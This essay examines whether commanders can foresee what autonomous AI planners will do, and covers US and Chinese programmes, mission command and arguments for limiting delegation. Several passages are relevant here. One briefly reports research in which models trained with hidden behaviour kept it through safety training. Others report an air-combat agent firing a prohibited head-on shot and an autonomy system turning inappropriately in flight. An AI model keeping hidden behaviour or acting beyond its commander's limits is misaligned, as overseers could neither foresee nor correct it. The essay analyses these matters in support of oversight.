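# Can Commanders Predict What an Autonomous Military Planner Will Do?

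## What an autonomous planner does and what its commanders need to foresee

An autonomous planning system, or planner, is software that generates courses of action towards a goal, selects one and revises the choice as events unfold. In a military headquarters, it takes over work from staff officers on behalf of a principal, the commander or government that sets the goal and answers for the consequences. Armed forces have long used computers to schedule flights and route supplies. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, have expanded the range of planning that software can do, because they can read orders and intelligence reports and draft plans in the format staff officers use.

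A commander who hands planning over to software needs some idea beforehand of what it will do. How accurately the commander can predict this depends heavily on how much the planner decides alone, which is easiest to see by comparison with how staff plan without an autonomous planner.

### How staff make a plan

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0* describes joint planning for American forces as deciding how to use military capabilities in time and space to reach an objective, while considering the risks. In a hypothetical case, a brigade of about 4,000 soldiers must bring supplies and reinforcements to a besieged coastal town within 72 hours. One road follows the coast and passes a hospital. Another runs inland over a bridge, close to the border of a neutral country.

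The Army War College's *AY23 Campaign Planning Handbook* lists the planning steps in order: mission analysis, development of courses of action, analysis and wargaming, comparison, approval, and writing the plan or order. Mission analysis establishes what the brigade has to achieve, what it may not do, and how many lorries and how much fuel it has. Meanwhile, the intelligence staff study the ground and the enemy and estimate what the enemy is most likely to try. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, a South Korean proposal for automating the process, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) stress that if this estimate is wrong, a scheme of manoeuvre based on it may miss its objective, however well the staff worked it out.

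A course of action is one candidate way of carrying out the mission, detailed enough to compare with others. Here the candidates might be the coast road, the inland road and a landing by sea. An older edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning*, an American doctrine publication, requires the combatant commands (the top American headquarters, each responsible for a region or a function) to offer their superiors several feasible options. Staff then wargame each option, with some officers playing the brigade and others the enemy, and work through the operation move by move to find the weak points. The commander approves one option, and the order sets out what each unit must do and by when. The order also includes standing guidance, which applies until someone changes it. This guidance includes rules of engagement, which define when, where and how soldiers may use force, and the commander's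 intent, a short statement of the purpose and the desired end that subordinates follow when the order no longer fits the situation.

Every plan has decision points, where someone must choose how to proceed. At hour 20, for example, the brigade's scouts will report whether the inland bridge still stands. If it is down, the staff have a branch ready, a prepared alternative that sends the column to a ford upstream. They may also have a sequel, a plan for what the brigade does after it reaches the town. Staff can prepare only a limited number of branches and sequels. Five decision points with two possible answers each give 32 paths through the operation, and real decision points usually have more than two answers.

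An unforeseen decision point is one that neither the plan nor the guidance covers. For example, at hour 30 the enemy company holding the ford offers to surrender if the column halts for the night. A captain on the spot would radio headquarters or decide based on the commander's intent. If a planner is directing the brigade, it either makes the decision or hands it back to a human, which is called referral.

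### Where software enters

Software can help with each of these steps. It can extract facts from thousands of pages of reports, draft courses of action, simulate them and rank them. If a person approves the plan before the order goes out, that person can read the intended moves in advance and needs no special skill to foresee them. Foreseeing them is harder when the software chooses the plan, issues the order and keeps changing it without asking, because the commander then learns about the ford only when the column turns towards it.

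Much of what armed forces are now trying lies between those two arrangements. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) describes a series of US Air Force experiments from 2025, known as DASH, in which two vendors' systems produced over 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems in one hour, or about 300 per problem, and ranked them by the situation and the commander's intent. An officer under time pressure might look at only the first three or four. If the officer then approves the top option, the software has in practice made the choice. How much a planner decides therefore depends on the number of options, the time available and the ranking rule, as well as on whether an officer must approve the plan.

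An autonomous planner produces orders or recommendations for people and machines, possibly including autonomous weapons. Its reach is that of the whole force it directs, whereas an autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, finds and attacks targets by itself within the limits of its sensors, fuel and munitions. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is a headquarters for drones and robots, though its name might suggest that it also covers planners. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces at scale, with a first operating capability due by 1 October 2027. The stated mission does not mention planning software.

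Targeting aids are harder to distinguish from planners. A targeting aid searches sensor and intelligence data for things to strike and ranks them for a commander. Park and colleagues cite reports that Claude, a language model from Anthropic, helps with this inside the Maven Smart System, the American military's intelligence analysis platform. A planner has to work out what the force should do, in what order and for what purpose, and the best plan may not involve striking anything. Several of the products described below do both jobs, and their owners do not always say which job a claim is about.

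### Three definitions of predictability

Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" Their definition covers correct outcomes as well as errors. Suppose the planner finds a logging track through the forest that no officer had considered, and the brigade reaches the town with a day to spare. The software has worked as its makers intended, but nobody could have named the track when the operation began, so the episode is part of the predictability problem, just as a blunder would be. Correct outcomes matter here because the commander may not want them. If the track runs through a village and the enemy shells the village to stop the column, the planner has made a choice that was sound by every measure it used but that the commander would have forbidden.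 Taddeo and colleagues call such outcomes "formally correct (but unwanted)", and they base much of their advice on governing these systems on the possibility that such outcomes will occur.

Holland Michel (2020) writes in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), that an AI system should do what people expect of it and should do so for intelligible reasons. The first quality is predictability, and the second is understandability, the degree to which people can grasp why the system did what it did. A system can have either quality without the other. After twenty exercises, the staff may know that the planner always avoids the coast road in heavy rain without knowing why. Or the planner may explain clearly why the logging track was best, with fuel and travel times, but only an hour after the column has entered the forest. A commander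 has to foresee an action to prevent it, whereas an inquiry afterwards needs to know the reasons for it. *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR's announcement of the study, noted that there was still considerable ambiguity about what either word means for an intelligent system.

A third definition changes what is to be predicted. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate "key validity indicators", meaning measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. The paper illustrates this with six self-driving systems whose chance of completing a trip successfully varies with how winding the road is and how thick the fog is. Averaged over all conditions, each system has a 62.5% chance of success, but that average is of little help to someone planning a trip on a particular foggy evening. For one system, a simple curve based on how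 winding the road is predicts success quite well. For another, a curve based on fog does, and two more need both variables. The failures of the last two follow a complicated pattern or none. The paper argues that, other things being equal, people should prefer systems whose failures they can foresee. It also proposes using a second model solely to estimate the first one's chance of success in each case, so that users can decline cases where that chance is low.

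The idea applies fairly easily to a planner. Two planners might each succeed in five exercises out of eight, but one fails whenever the enemy jams the radios, while the other fails with no visible pattern. A commander can work with the first by taking back control when the jamming starts. The difficulty is getting enough comparable trials to find such a pattern. A developer can collect data from thousands of trips on foggy, winding roads, while a headquarters has only a few exercises a year and may have no wartime data.

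### Moves, results and limits

These definitions differ partly because "what will it do?" can refer to the planner's moves, its results, or the limits it will stay within. A commander may want to foresee any of these, and each would call for a different prediction about the relief of the coastal town.

The moves are the most detailed: which road the column takes, which battalion leaves first, what happens at hour 20. Some people in the brigade need to know them in advance. The officer responsible for fuel, for example, has to place the depots before the column sets out, and a depot on the coast road is useless to a column in the forest. For the operation as a whole, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* considers it impractical to anticipate every step, and possibly undesirable, since people also want outputs they could not have produced themselves. Many of the planner's moves also depend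 on facts that do not exist yet, such as the state of the bridge. For those moves, a commander can get at most a conditional forecast (if the bridge is down, the column goes to the ford), and even this assumes that the same inputs produce the same plan. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so two runs on identical reports can produce plans that use different roads.

Results are what the operation brings about, such as whether the brigade arrives within 72 hours, how many soldiers it loses on the way, and what condition the town is in afterwards. A forecast of results is normally a probability, for example that the column arrives on time in nine out of ten simulated runs. Such a forecast can be accurate even when nobody can predict which road the column will take. A commander may also know every move in the plan and still be unable to predict the results, because they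 also depend on the enemy and the weather. The shelled village illustrates a weakness of these forecasts, which is that they cover only the outcomes somebody thought to measure. A column that arrives on time counts as a success whatever happened along the track.

Limits are things the planner will not do, such as sending the column across the neutral border or firing artillery within 500 metres of the hospital. A forecast based on limits rules out some moves and leaves all the others open. For a government whose chief fear is a wider war, it may be the only forecast that matters. How much confidence it deserves depends on how the limit is worded. If the limit is a line on the map, a separate program can compare coordinates and check every order before it goes out. But an instruction to avoid provoking the neutral government requires judgement, and the planner may judge a route differently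 from the minister who wrote the instruction. A planner can also obey every limit without achieving anything, for example by leaving the brigade in its barracks.

### Predictable to the commander and to the enemy

The enemy would also like to foresee the planner's moves, and can exploit a planner that always responds to the same situation in the same way. Game theory's standard remedy is a mixed strategy, a rule for choosing among moves at random, with a fixed probability for each.

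Suppose the enemy has enough troops for one ambush. The brigade would lose 30 lorries if ambushed on the coast road and 20 on the inland road. If the planner always takes the inland road, an enemy who has noticed this will wait there and destroy 20. If the planner instead chooses at random, taking the coast road with probability 0.4 and the inland road with probability 0.6, the expected loss is 0.4 × 30 = 12 lorries when the enemy waits on the coast and 0.6 × 20 = 12 when the enemy waits inland. Even learning these probabilities would not help the enemy. The commander cannot know in advance which road the planner will choose, but can state the average loss and be sure that neither road crosses the border.

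The draw need not surprise the commander either. If the planner makes it the evening before, the headquarters knows all night which road the brigade will take, without the enemy knowing. Secrecy about the draw protects the brigade, and the commander can still check the result whenever there is time. The commander has little time to do so when the planner revises the plan every few minutes under fire. A planner that the staff can rehearse thoroughly also carries a risk, because an enemy who steals a copy can rehearse it too.

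### What is in use at the end of 2026

The largest declared programme is Agent Network, an American project. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, listed it among seven "pace-setting projects" in its AI strategy of January 2026. The strategy called for AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf) to support battle management and decisions, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Pentagon launched the project in June. Its official release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, states that the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. It also states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.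 Pentagon officials cited by MeriTalk, a trade outlet, say that the agents will recommend courses of action, that people will hold "supervisory roles", and that the first uses concern military decision-making and predictive targeting.

The public statements could describe either supervising a process or making each decision in it. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, an unnamed Pentagon intelligence security official with no direct part in the programme was enthusiastic about agents in general but conceded that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

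Thunderforge is older and closer to actual planning. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which links the Pentagon to commercial technology firms, chose the company Scale AI to build it. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reported that the system was to automate staff work, help draft plans and run AI wargames of alternative courses of action, first for the American headquarters responsible for the Indo-Pacific and for Europe. DefenseScoop (2025) listed its intended uses as campaign development, the allocation of resources across a theatre of war and strategic assessment, all of which are much broader than planning single strikes. Scale AI said the tools would be "always under human oversight". An IEEE Spectrum summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, described an experimental system in its early stages, with agents that criticise war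 plans and flag weaknesses staff have missed. The Indo-Pacific headquarters tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025.

*Breaking Defense Highlights Agentic AI for Faster Military Mission Planning* (2026), a notice on the website Newsroom America, reports that both headquarters were using Thunderforge by October 2026. It also reports that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster in independent tests, with work at least as good as that of control groups. These figures deserve caution because the notice promotes a Scale AI publication and does not identify who ran the tests. The reported results also cover only the speed and quality of staff work, not whether anyone could foresee what the tool would propose.

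Scale AI aims to go further. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post on the company's website, Tadross and Jonker (2026) promise "living plans" that repair themselves as the battlefield changes. They want commanders to direct the machine's logic and set strategic intent instead of reviewing the details. Such a system would be a planner in the full sense. The passage is mostly in the future tense, and its writers work for the company that hopes to sell the system.

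Other American work is experimental. COA-GPT, a testbed of the US Army Research Laboratory, generates and compares courses of action. The laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes the testbed's part in an exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. The programme manager, Amar Marathe, said that conveying intent clearly to machines across a scattered team was a major scientific hurdle. The testbed lets officers draw on a shared map to convey their intent. US Space Command was more cautious in November 2025. Its staff used three AI tools to help develop the command's campaign order for 2026 and checked the output. Oxford (2026), in *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning*, reports that one of the organisers called this procedure "AI generated, human curated".

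*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese researchers, most of them at Zhengzhou University, describes a more self-contained design that divides planning between several language-model agents. One explores routes, one assesses the situation, one turns the commander's intent into a sequence of actions for several platforms, and a validator checks the sequence against hard constraints. A simulated opponent then attacks the plan, predicting the movements of the most important units and reacting to them. In simulation, the system raised mission success by 19.4% and cut operational cost by 41.7%, compared with a single language model that wrote the plan in one step. For a commander trying to foresee what the planner will do, the validator is an attempt to guarantee limits, and the simulated opponent is an attempt to forecast results against an enemy who adapts. Both have been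 shown to work only in simulation. The paper offers no evidence about what the Chinese armed forces actually use, and Tadross and Jonker's claim about Chinese "command brains" comes from a company arguing that America must hurry.

According to their owners, none of these systems is a fully autonomous strategic planner. The American owners say that people make the decisions, and the Chinese prototype has directed only simulated forces. These statements don't rule out a more independent system kept secret. Park and colleagues, two of whom work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency, complain that security restrictions make it difficult for outsiders to assess how mature planning systems are. The division of labour between people and machines is also changing. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the command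 keeps a human in the loop on all its agents' work for now and reviews from week to week what they may do alone.

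## The case for commanding a planner as a subordinate

Army Cyber Command reviews each week what its agents may do alone, much as a captain gives a new lieutenant small tasks first and more freedom as the results come in. Some officers want to command a planner as they would a human subordinate. A commander has never been able to predict which road a good officer will choose. She relies on him to understand the purpose, be competent and respect certain limits, and leaves the rest to him. On this view, a planner that meets the same conditions deserves the same latitude. Requiring commanders to predict its moves would hold software to a standard that no colonel has met, and would give up the speed and ingenuity that make it useful.

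### Why armies stopped writing detailed orders

This view is based on mission command, in which leaders tell subordinates clearly what to achieve and leave them considerable freedom in how to achieve it. Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI* gives the usual reasons for this practice: intelligence is never wholly accurate, conditions keep changing, and contact with headquarters often fails.

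The idea goes back to the nineteenth century, when industrial states began to field armies of more than a million people. McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues explain in *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (2024) that armies had outgrown their means of communication. A detailed order describes the situation as headquarters understood it when writing, and the enemy may have moved before a distant corps reads the order. Reformers such as the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke therefore trained officers to act on the commander's intent. Moltke chose his officers very selectively and aimed to make them interchangeable, so that they could predict one another's actions without exchanging messages.

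Moltke's army still depended on prediction, which complicates the claim that a commander can do without foresight. It selected and trained its officers beforehand so that a general who heard gunfire to the east could guess how his neighbour was responding.

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) gives the principles of mission command as mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative. Under these principles, the commander of the brigade relieving the coastal town has to know that the captain at the ford can get a column across a river, that he understands "relieve the town" as she does, what he will refuse to do, and when he will call her. She doesn't need to know where he will cross.

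Under mission command, commanders deliberately accept surprises about method. If the captain finds an unmarked track and saves half a day, the system has worked. Commanders also accept some failures, because officers who are free to experiment will sometimes choose badly. Surprises about purpose are harder to accept. Wilcox and Metcalf ask what happens when a subordinate's initiative in effect replaces the goals his commander set, or can succeed only with reserves that belong to someone else. Suppose the captain accepts the enemy company's surrender and halts for the night. This small victory may cause him to miss the 72-hour deadline, and whether he sees this depends on how well he understands why the deadline exists.

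### Nichols's argument

Nichols (2026), a US Air Force cyber officer, makes the most direct case for extending mission command to software in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*. He first classifies AI agents as subordinates. In June 2026 a national security memorandum ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, so that such systems "respect the chain of command". Nichols responds that respect requires discretion, the ability to follow or break a rule, and that agents, unlike tools, have it. He adds that the Army calls its mine-detection dogs tools, yet assigns dog teams missions and tracks their readiness.

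A commander has to understand subordinates before giving them intent, so the next step is to qualify agents on real tasks, much as the services certify soldiers. Nichols recommends using the raw task results of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, though he acknowledges that they are very uneven. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. It wrote software exploits that would take a well-paid expert a working day, but it failed to solve one cryptanalysis problem, as did every other model in the suite.

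These results weaken the analogy more than Nichols acknowledges. A commander who knows that an officer can plan a night river crossing assumes the officer can also read a map, because in people the hard skill depends on the easy one. That inference can fail for a model, so the easy tasks need separate tests. But no one can write a test for an unforeseen decision point.

Once the commander knows what the agents can do, she translates her intent into terms they can carry out. Nichols offers his own experience as evidence that agents can receive intent: he failed to convey it at first, refined his approach and eventually learned how. The commander then builds trust by watching agents work after they have lost contact with headquarters, because mission command requires subordinates to keep pursuing her intent when cut off. Nichols therefore wants units to hold their own models instead of renting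 access to a company's servers. An enemy can cut or corrupt the link to a data centre, and a contract dispute can end access before the fighting starts. He cites this year's order to federal agencies to drop Anthropic's models. Defense One (2026) reports that military users are similarly moving from big-name models to smaller custom ones that offer more control.

The last step concerns responsibility. When a person fails, the service can retrain, relieve or punish him. An agent can't be held accountable, so Nichols assigns the whole risk to the commander who fielded it, including the risk from orders that agents issue to each other and no human wrote. He wants to prevent people from avoiding responsibility by blaming an agent.

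Nichols's own experience comes from commanding agents as a hobby since 2023. He now has dozens, which run on six graphics cards and a stack of Mac minis in his basement in Maryland and try to buy underpriced AI hardware before resellers do. He describes no enemy who jams them or feeds them false reports, and their mistakes cost him money. He concedes that his basement experience does not translate to a fight and that "nobody audits me but me". He therefore proposes a trial in which about six officers would each command an agentic unit for a year. Each unit would have ten people, including a lawyer and a technical certifying officer. The units would start with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use physical force.

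US Cyber Command already does some of the testing he asks for, though it draws a different conclusion about autonomy. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), an official named Novotny said the command establishes what a model must and must not do, then proves that the model complies. He also said the command would never unleash a tool with no human in the loop.

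### Planners on the staff and intent in the software

Nichols leaves the choice of purpose to people and the execution to agents. Liikola and Blomvall, two Finnish Border Guard officers, go further in *Beyond Linear Planning* (2025). They want agents to become "active participants in operational design", shaping strategy as well as carrying out tasks. They picture planning teams of four people and two agents, or three of each, in which the agents predict, criticise, advise and perhaps even lead.

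Liikola and Blomvall also want more "paradigmatic surprise," their term for actions that an opponent cannot make sense of with existing concepts. One example is Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 by soldiers without insignia, whom Western media still called separatists more than two weeks later. Liikola and Blomvall point out that the attacker's own planning group devised the operation, so it surprised only the other side. A planner that invented something comparable by itself might surprise both sides. Their examples therefore support mixed teams, where people can watch an idea take shape, more than they support a planner working alone. They also warn that too much autonomy can obscure accountability and increase strategic uncertainty, especially when commanders cannot understand what the agents are doing.

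Their article argues from theory and military history. In the most relevant experiment it cites, a study of emergency response by Nathan McNeese and colleagues, teams that included AI clearly outperformed all-human teams in shared awareness of the situation and in efficiency, but their members felt that they shared less of their thinking. If this carries over to military staffs, a commander cannot judge from good performance alone whether her team understands the planner.

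At a conference in Denver in 2019, David Kumashiro, then an Air Force brigadier general, suggested that part of "the understanding, the intent, and the trust of the joint force commander" could take the form of an AI program. Breaking Defense interpreted this to mean that a commander could adjust the parameters of every subordinate's AI adviser while also instructing the subordinates in person.

This would make prediction easier than words do for anything that can be expressed as a parameter. A commander who doubles the penalty for lost lorries can rerun the plan and see what changes before the column leaves. Trust is harder to express as a number, though it might be represented by the amount of force the planner may commit before referring the decision. Kumashiro still wanted a person to judge whether the output made sense, and he wanted frequent practice in fighting without a network.

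In *Alexa, Write my OPORD*, Wong describes a related idea from naval theorists Harrison Schramm and Bryan Clark. The commander broadcasts tasks with their constraints and priorities, units bid for them much as ride-hailing drivers accept rides, and software assigns the tasks. The commander knows the terms of the auction but does not know in advance which units will get the tasks.

### What makes an officer predictable

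Whether a planner can replace an officer depends on what makes the officer predictable. McDowell and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, propose that many command procedures evolved to suit human minds under stress. Staff repeat information, communicate it in several forms, develop ideas in groups and restate them in new words. These habits give people enough understanding and trust to keep working towards the same end, but attempts to introduce advanced technology often replace them. McDowell and colleagues report no experiment to support this proposal. If they are right, a planner that turns an order into a finished plan within seconds skips the stage at which a commander learns how her subordinate understood her.

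A commander can rely on prohibitions she never mentions, because her officers learned them at the same schools. A planner has at most a substitute for that shared training. In AlphaDogfight, a simulated air-combat contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, software from Heron Systems beat an experienced pilot 15–0. War on the Rocks' *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (2023) reports that the software fired at its opponent head-on, a shot that pilot training prohibits because of the risk of collision. A commander of human pilots could have assumed that none of them would try it. Some companies are trying to give AI agents such training. According to OODA Loop's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war*, Edgerunner AI had former operators and other experts train its agent, WarClaw, on actual military tasks, but the brief gives no results.

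Doctrine is easier to provide, since a planner can store every manual, but the planner may still not use the terms as staff do. In a fictional story in Wong's article, a planner keeps confusing "delay", "disrupt" and "destroy", three tasks with distinct effects on an enemy formation. The story is not evidence about real systems, but a real planner could be tested for this confusion by giving it orders that differ only in that verb and checking whether the plans differ as they should.

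Planners most clearly lack a career and a fear of punishment. An officer tempted to cross the neutral border also thinks of the court martial, and his commander can count on that. Headquarters can withdraw or retrain a planner, and its developers have rewarded some outputs and penalised others during training, but neither gives it anything to lose at the moment of decision. Penalties in training may also fail to change some behaviour. Nichols cites work in which Anthropic trained models with hidden behaviour that survived later safety training. His solution, making the commander bear the risk, gives her a strong reason to be careful, but it makes the planner more predictable only to the extent that she tests it harder or gives it less freedom.

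Common sense has to cover whatever training, doctrine and fear leave out, and software's common sense is erratic. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) describes the first live flight of the autonomy software for the Air Force's new uncrewed combat aircraft. The software had to hold an altitude and an airspeed and stay inside an area on the map, which Search considers easy for a human or an ordinary autopilot. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search, the supervising test pilot, put the aircraft on a planned heading. As with the ten-second task that Claude Mythos Preview failed, software went wrong on something a person does easily, though flying a patrol is very different from planning a campaign.

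In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, estimates that the intent for an AI system directing a future war would probably run to tens of thousands of pages because the system would lack common sense. Past war plans could be shorter partly because their writers trusted human commanders to make morally correct decisions about lethal force, whereas software would need those concerns spelled out. Lacey is guessing about a system that doesn't exist, but an intent anywhere near that long would be closer to the detailed orders that Moltke's generation gave up.

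Wilcox and Metcalf make the stronger claim that generative AI, by its nature, cannot draw the inferences that unprecedented situations require. They describe a July 2025 exercise in which trainee Army strategists worked out a response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the trainees nor Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o, brought up Taiwan, but an experienced facilitator noticed the omission. The exercise therefore shows a gap between experts and novices at least as clearly as one between people and software. Newer models have also long since surpassed GPT-4o, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their wargame evidence anecdotal.

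Long acquaintance is the one source of predictability that might work better with a planner than with an officer, because staff can put software through hundreds of rehearsals in the time it takes to get to know one major. Search wants simulators to show operators how reliably an agent performs each task under given conditions, and *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) recommends that officers learn how agents work by building them. But an update can suddenly make much of this knowledge obsolete. Search observes that even ten thousand years of perfect training data would not protect an agent from a bug in its latest software. Nichols wants certifying officers to retest a model whenever a commander retrains it. Wilcox and Metcalf also report that the models in an Army War College experiment lacked reliable long-term memory, so a planner may be no better adapted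 to its commander after months of use, even if she has come to know the planner better.

Copies of one planner are more interchangeable than Moltke could have made his officers, so staff who know how one copy behaves know how the others behave too. But the copies can also fail together. As Nichols puts it, one soldier's bad day does not affect a thousand others, but agents may all run on the same model. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this "algorithmic monoculture" and fear that it removes the variety of thinking that lets people notice what a shared model misses.

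### Human subordinates surprise their commanders too

Advocates answer many of these objections by arguing that people have similar flaws. Nichols admits that his agents are sometimes strange, and says the same of the airmen he once commanded. At the Denver conference, the Army's Richard Coffman, then a brigadier general, said that soldiers scanning through a gunsight detect only 80 to 85% of what is there. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which human staff took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were viable. An AI system took under a minute, and 97% of its courses of action were viable. The system's vendor had cleaned up the data first. "Viable" meant that a plan could work with the available fuel and forces, so the figures don't measure whether either side's plans followed the commander's intent.

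Search argues that the reason to buy an agent is its ability to improvise. If a patrol area loses one corner, a human pilot adjusts the route slightly, while an agent may cut across to cover more ground. Operators who treat every such departure as a malfunction gain little over using a remote-controlled drone. Search wants operators to judge surprises on their merits, but admits that no existing guidance teaches them to tell a clever move from a malfunction. *Cockpit or Command Center*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also calls for a clear concept of mission command for autonomous aircraft.

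Software is also easier to examine than an officer. Staff who have kept a planner's inputs can rerun a decision with one fact changed, and engineers with access to the model can try to find the cause of a mistake inside it. Nobody can do either with a human officer. Nichols adds that correcting a flaw in a shared model can correct it in every copy. This is an advantage over people, provided that the unit controls the model.

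The comparison of error rates is less persuasive. A commander whose gunners miss about one target in six knows roughly when they will miss, because darkness and fatigue affect her too. She can also put a second gunner on watch. She lacks that intuition about a planner's failures, and a second copy of the same model may miss the same target. Coffman explained how fallible gunners are, but he did not want to give a robotic vehicle a gunner's latitude. He wanted it to do "exactly what I say is okay or not okay".

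### What would show that the analogy holds

A direct test would compare how well commanders predict a planner and a human deputy. Some commanders would work with a planner for several months, and others with a human deputy for the same period. Exercise controllers would then present situations that neither the plan nor the guidance covered. Before seeing the subordinate's choice, each commander would write down the move she expected, its likely result and the limits she was sure the subordinate would respect. If commanders predicted the planner about as well as the deputy, especially on limits, the case for treating it as a subordinate would be strong. If they predicted its routine decisions well but its unforeseen ones badly, they would have learned its habits but not how it judges new situations.

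The controllers should repeat the exercise after a software update, and again with communications cut. They should also run several copies of the planner at once to see whether their mistakes coincide. They could also hold back some of the qualification tasks and test whether success on the rest predicts success on those. If it doesn't, a planner's certificate is evidence only about the tasks it lists, whereas an officer's is also evidence about unlisted tasks.

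Nichols's proposed units would already preserve model versions, mission orders, agents' taskings and human interventions. Commanders would have to add their written forecasts, which would take a few minutes per decision.

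## The case for not delegating what cannot be foreseen

Suppose officers commanded a planner for a year, wrote down before each decision what they expected it to do, and were often wrong. An advocate of mission command might recommend more rehearsal. Others would conclude that the planner should make fewer decisions, because they think a commander should delegate only decisions whose consequences she can anticipate well enough to answer for, even if the planner would probably handle the rest competently. In the relief of the coastal town, the commander might let software schedule the fuel and compare the roads, but she would decide whether to halt for the enemy company that offers to surrender at the ford.

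The arguments for this view come from risk management, economics and the law of war, and refuting one would not weaken the others.

### Unwanted results from a planner that works properly

Taddeo and colleagues argue that designing, developing and deploying an AI system involves so many steps that nobody can account for every source of error or every behaviour that may emerge. They add that even if the engineers make no mistakes, the system may produce formally correct but unwanted outcomes that nobody could have foreseen at deployment.

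This second step matters more because it means better engineering cannot fully solve the problem. The planner that sends the column down the logging track has no bug to fix. Whoever set its goals listed time, losses and fuel, and left out the village because no officer knew of the track. They can add villages to the list afterwards, but they may have left out something else.

Taddeo and colleagues therefore recommend managing the risk with a principle from British safety regulation, which requires operators of hazardous plants to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An operator must keep reducing a risk until the effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose the planner changes the column's route 30 times in 72 hours, and the column waits 20 minutes each time for an officer's approval. Checking every change would delay the column by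 ten hours. Checking only the changes that take it near the neutral border or through an inhabited place, perhaps four of them, would delay it by 80 minutes. A headquarters following the principle would have to check those four, because an 80-minute delay is minor compared with a border incident, but it could reasonably decline to check all 30.

Taddeo and colleagues hold that the greater the impact of the decisions a system supports, the greater the duty of care on its designers and users, and the less risk they may accept. The same software could therefore have wide latitude over fuel deliveries and almost none near the border. Taddeo and colleagues also want standards, certificates and audits to cover the whole team of people and machines, since a planner that is safe with a full staff may not be safe with two tired officers.

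ALARP is hard to apply here because it requires some estimate of the risk, and nobody has imagined the outcomes at issue. No one can show that their probability is low, or that a safeguard has lowered it. Taken strictly, the argument would also rule out delegating to people, because a captain can carry out an order exactly and still produce results his commander hates. Taddeo and colleagues concede that a framework based on ALARP would also need further policy, guidance and training. A stronger reply is that a headquarters can limit the damage from an outcome without knowing what the outcome will be. A planner that controls forty lorries and no artillery can do only limited harm. This justifies limits on the planner's resources and authority, but justifying tighter limits than those on a general with the same force would require showing that the general is easier to anticipate.

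### Better predictions and the value of outcomes

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information from the data available, which includes recognising an object in a photograph as well as forecasting. Judgment means deciding what each outcome is worth. Machine learning has made prediction easier. They expect this to raise the demand for judgment, as cheaper bread does for butter, because someone must decide what is at stake in each prediction.

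Better predictions alone would not determine whether the brigade should accept the surrender at the ford. Suppose the planner estimates that fighting for the ford would cause 15 casualties and give the brigade an 80% chance of reaching the town on time, while halting for the night to accept the surrender would cause no casualties but reduce the chance to 50%. Fighting raises the chance by 30 percentage points, so it is the better choice only if arriving on time is worth more than 15 ÷ 0.3 = 50 casualties. More data could correct the planner's estimates, but whether arriving on time is worth that many casualties depends on what the government wants from the operation.

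Goldfarb and Lindsay do not oppose automation in general. If people can define precisely beforehand which action each situation calls for, one act of judgment can cover a large number of cases. They compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses lead directly to a treatment, while the right treatment for diabetes or depression varies from patient to patient. In their scheme, the case for automation depends on the difficulty of the judgment and the supply of data:

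| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgment defined in advance** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

An autonomous planner does work from both cells of the bottom row. It drafts and compares courses of action, a task in which Goldfarb and Lindsay expect software to help people who put considerable effort into guiding and auditing it. It also chooses between those courses of action, often with limited and unreliable information, and in those cases they would leave the decision to a person. They also argue that if a planner becomes good at solving one kind of problem, a clever opponent will change the problem. For example, an enemy who has noticed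 that the planner avoids casualties could offer to surrender at the ford simply to delay the column.

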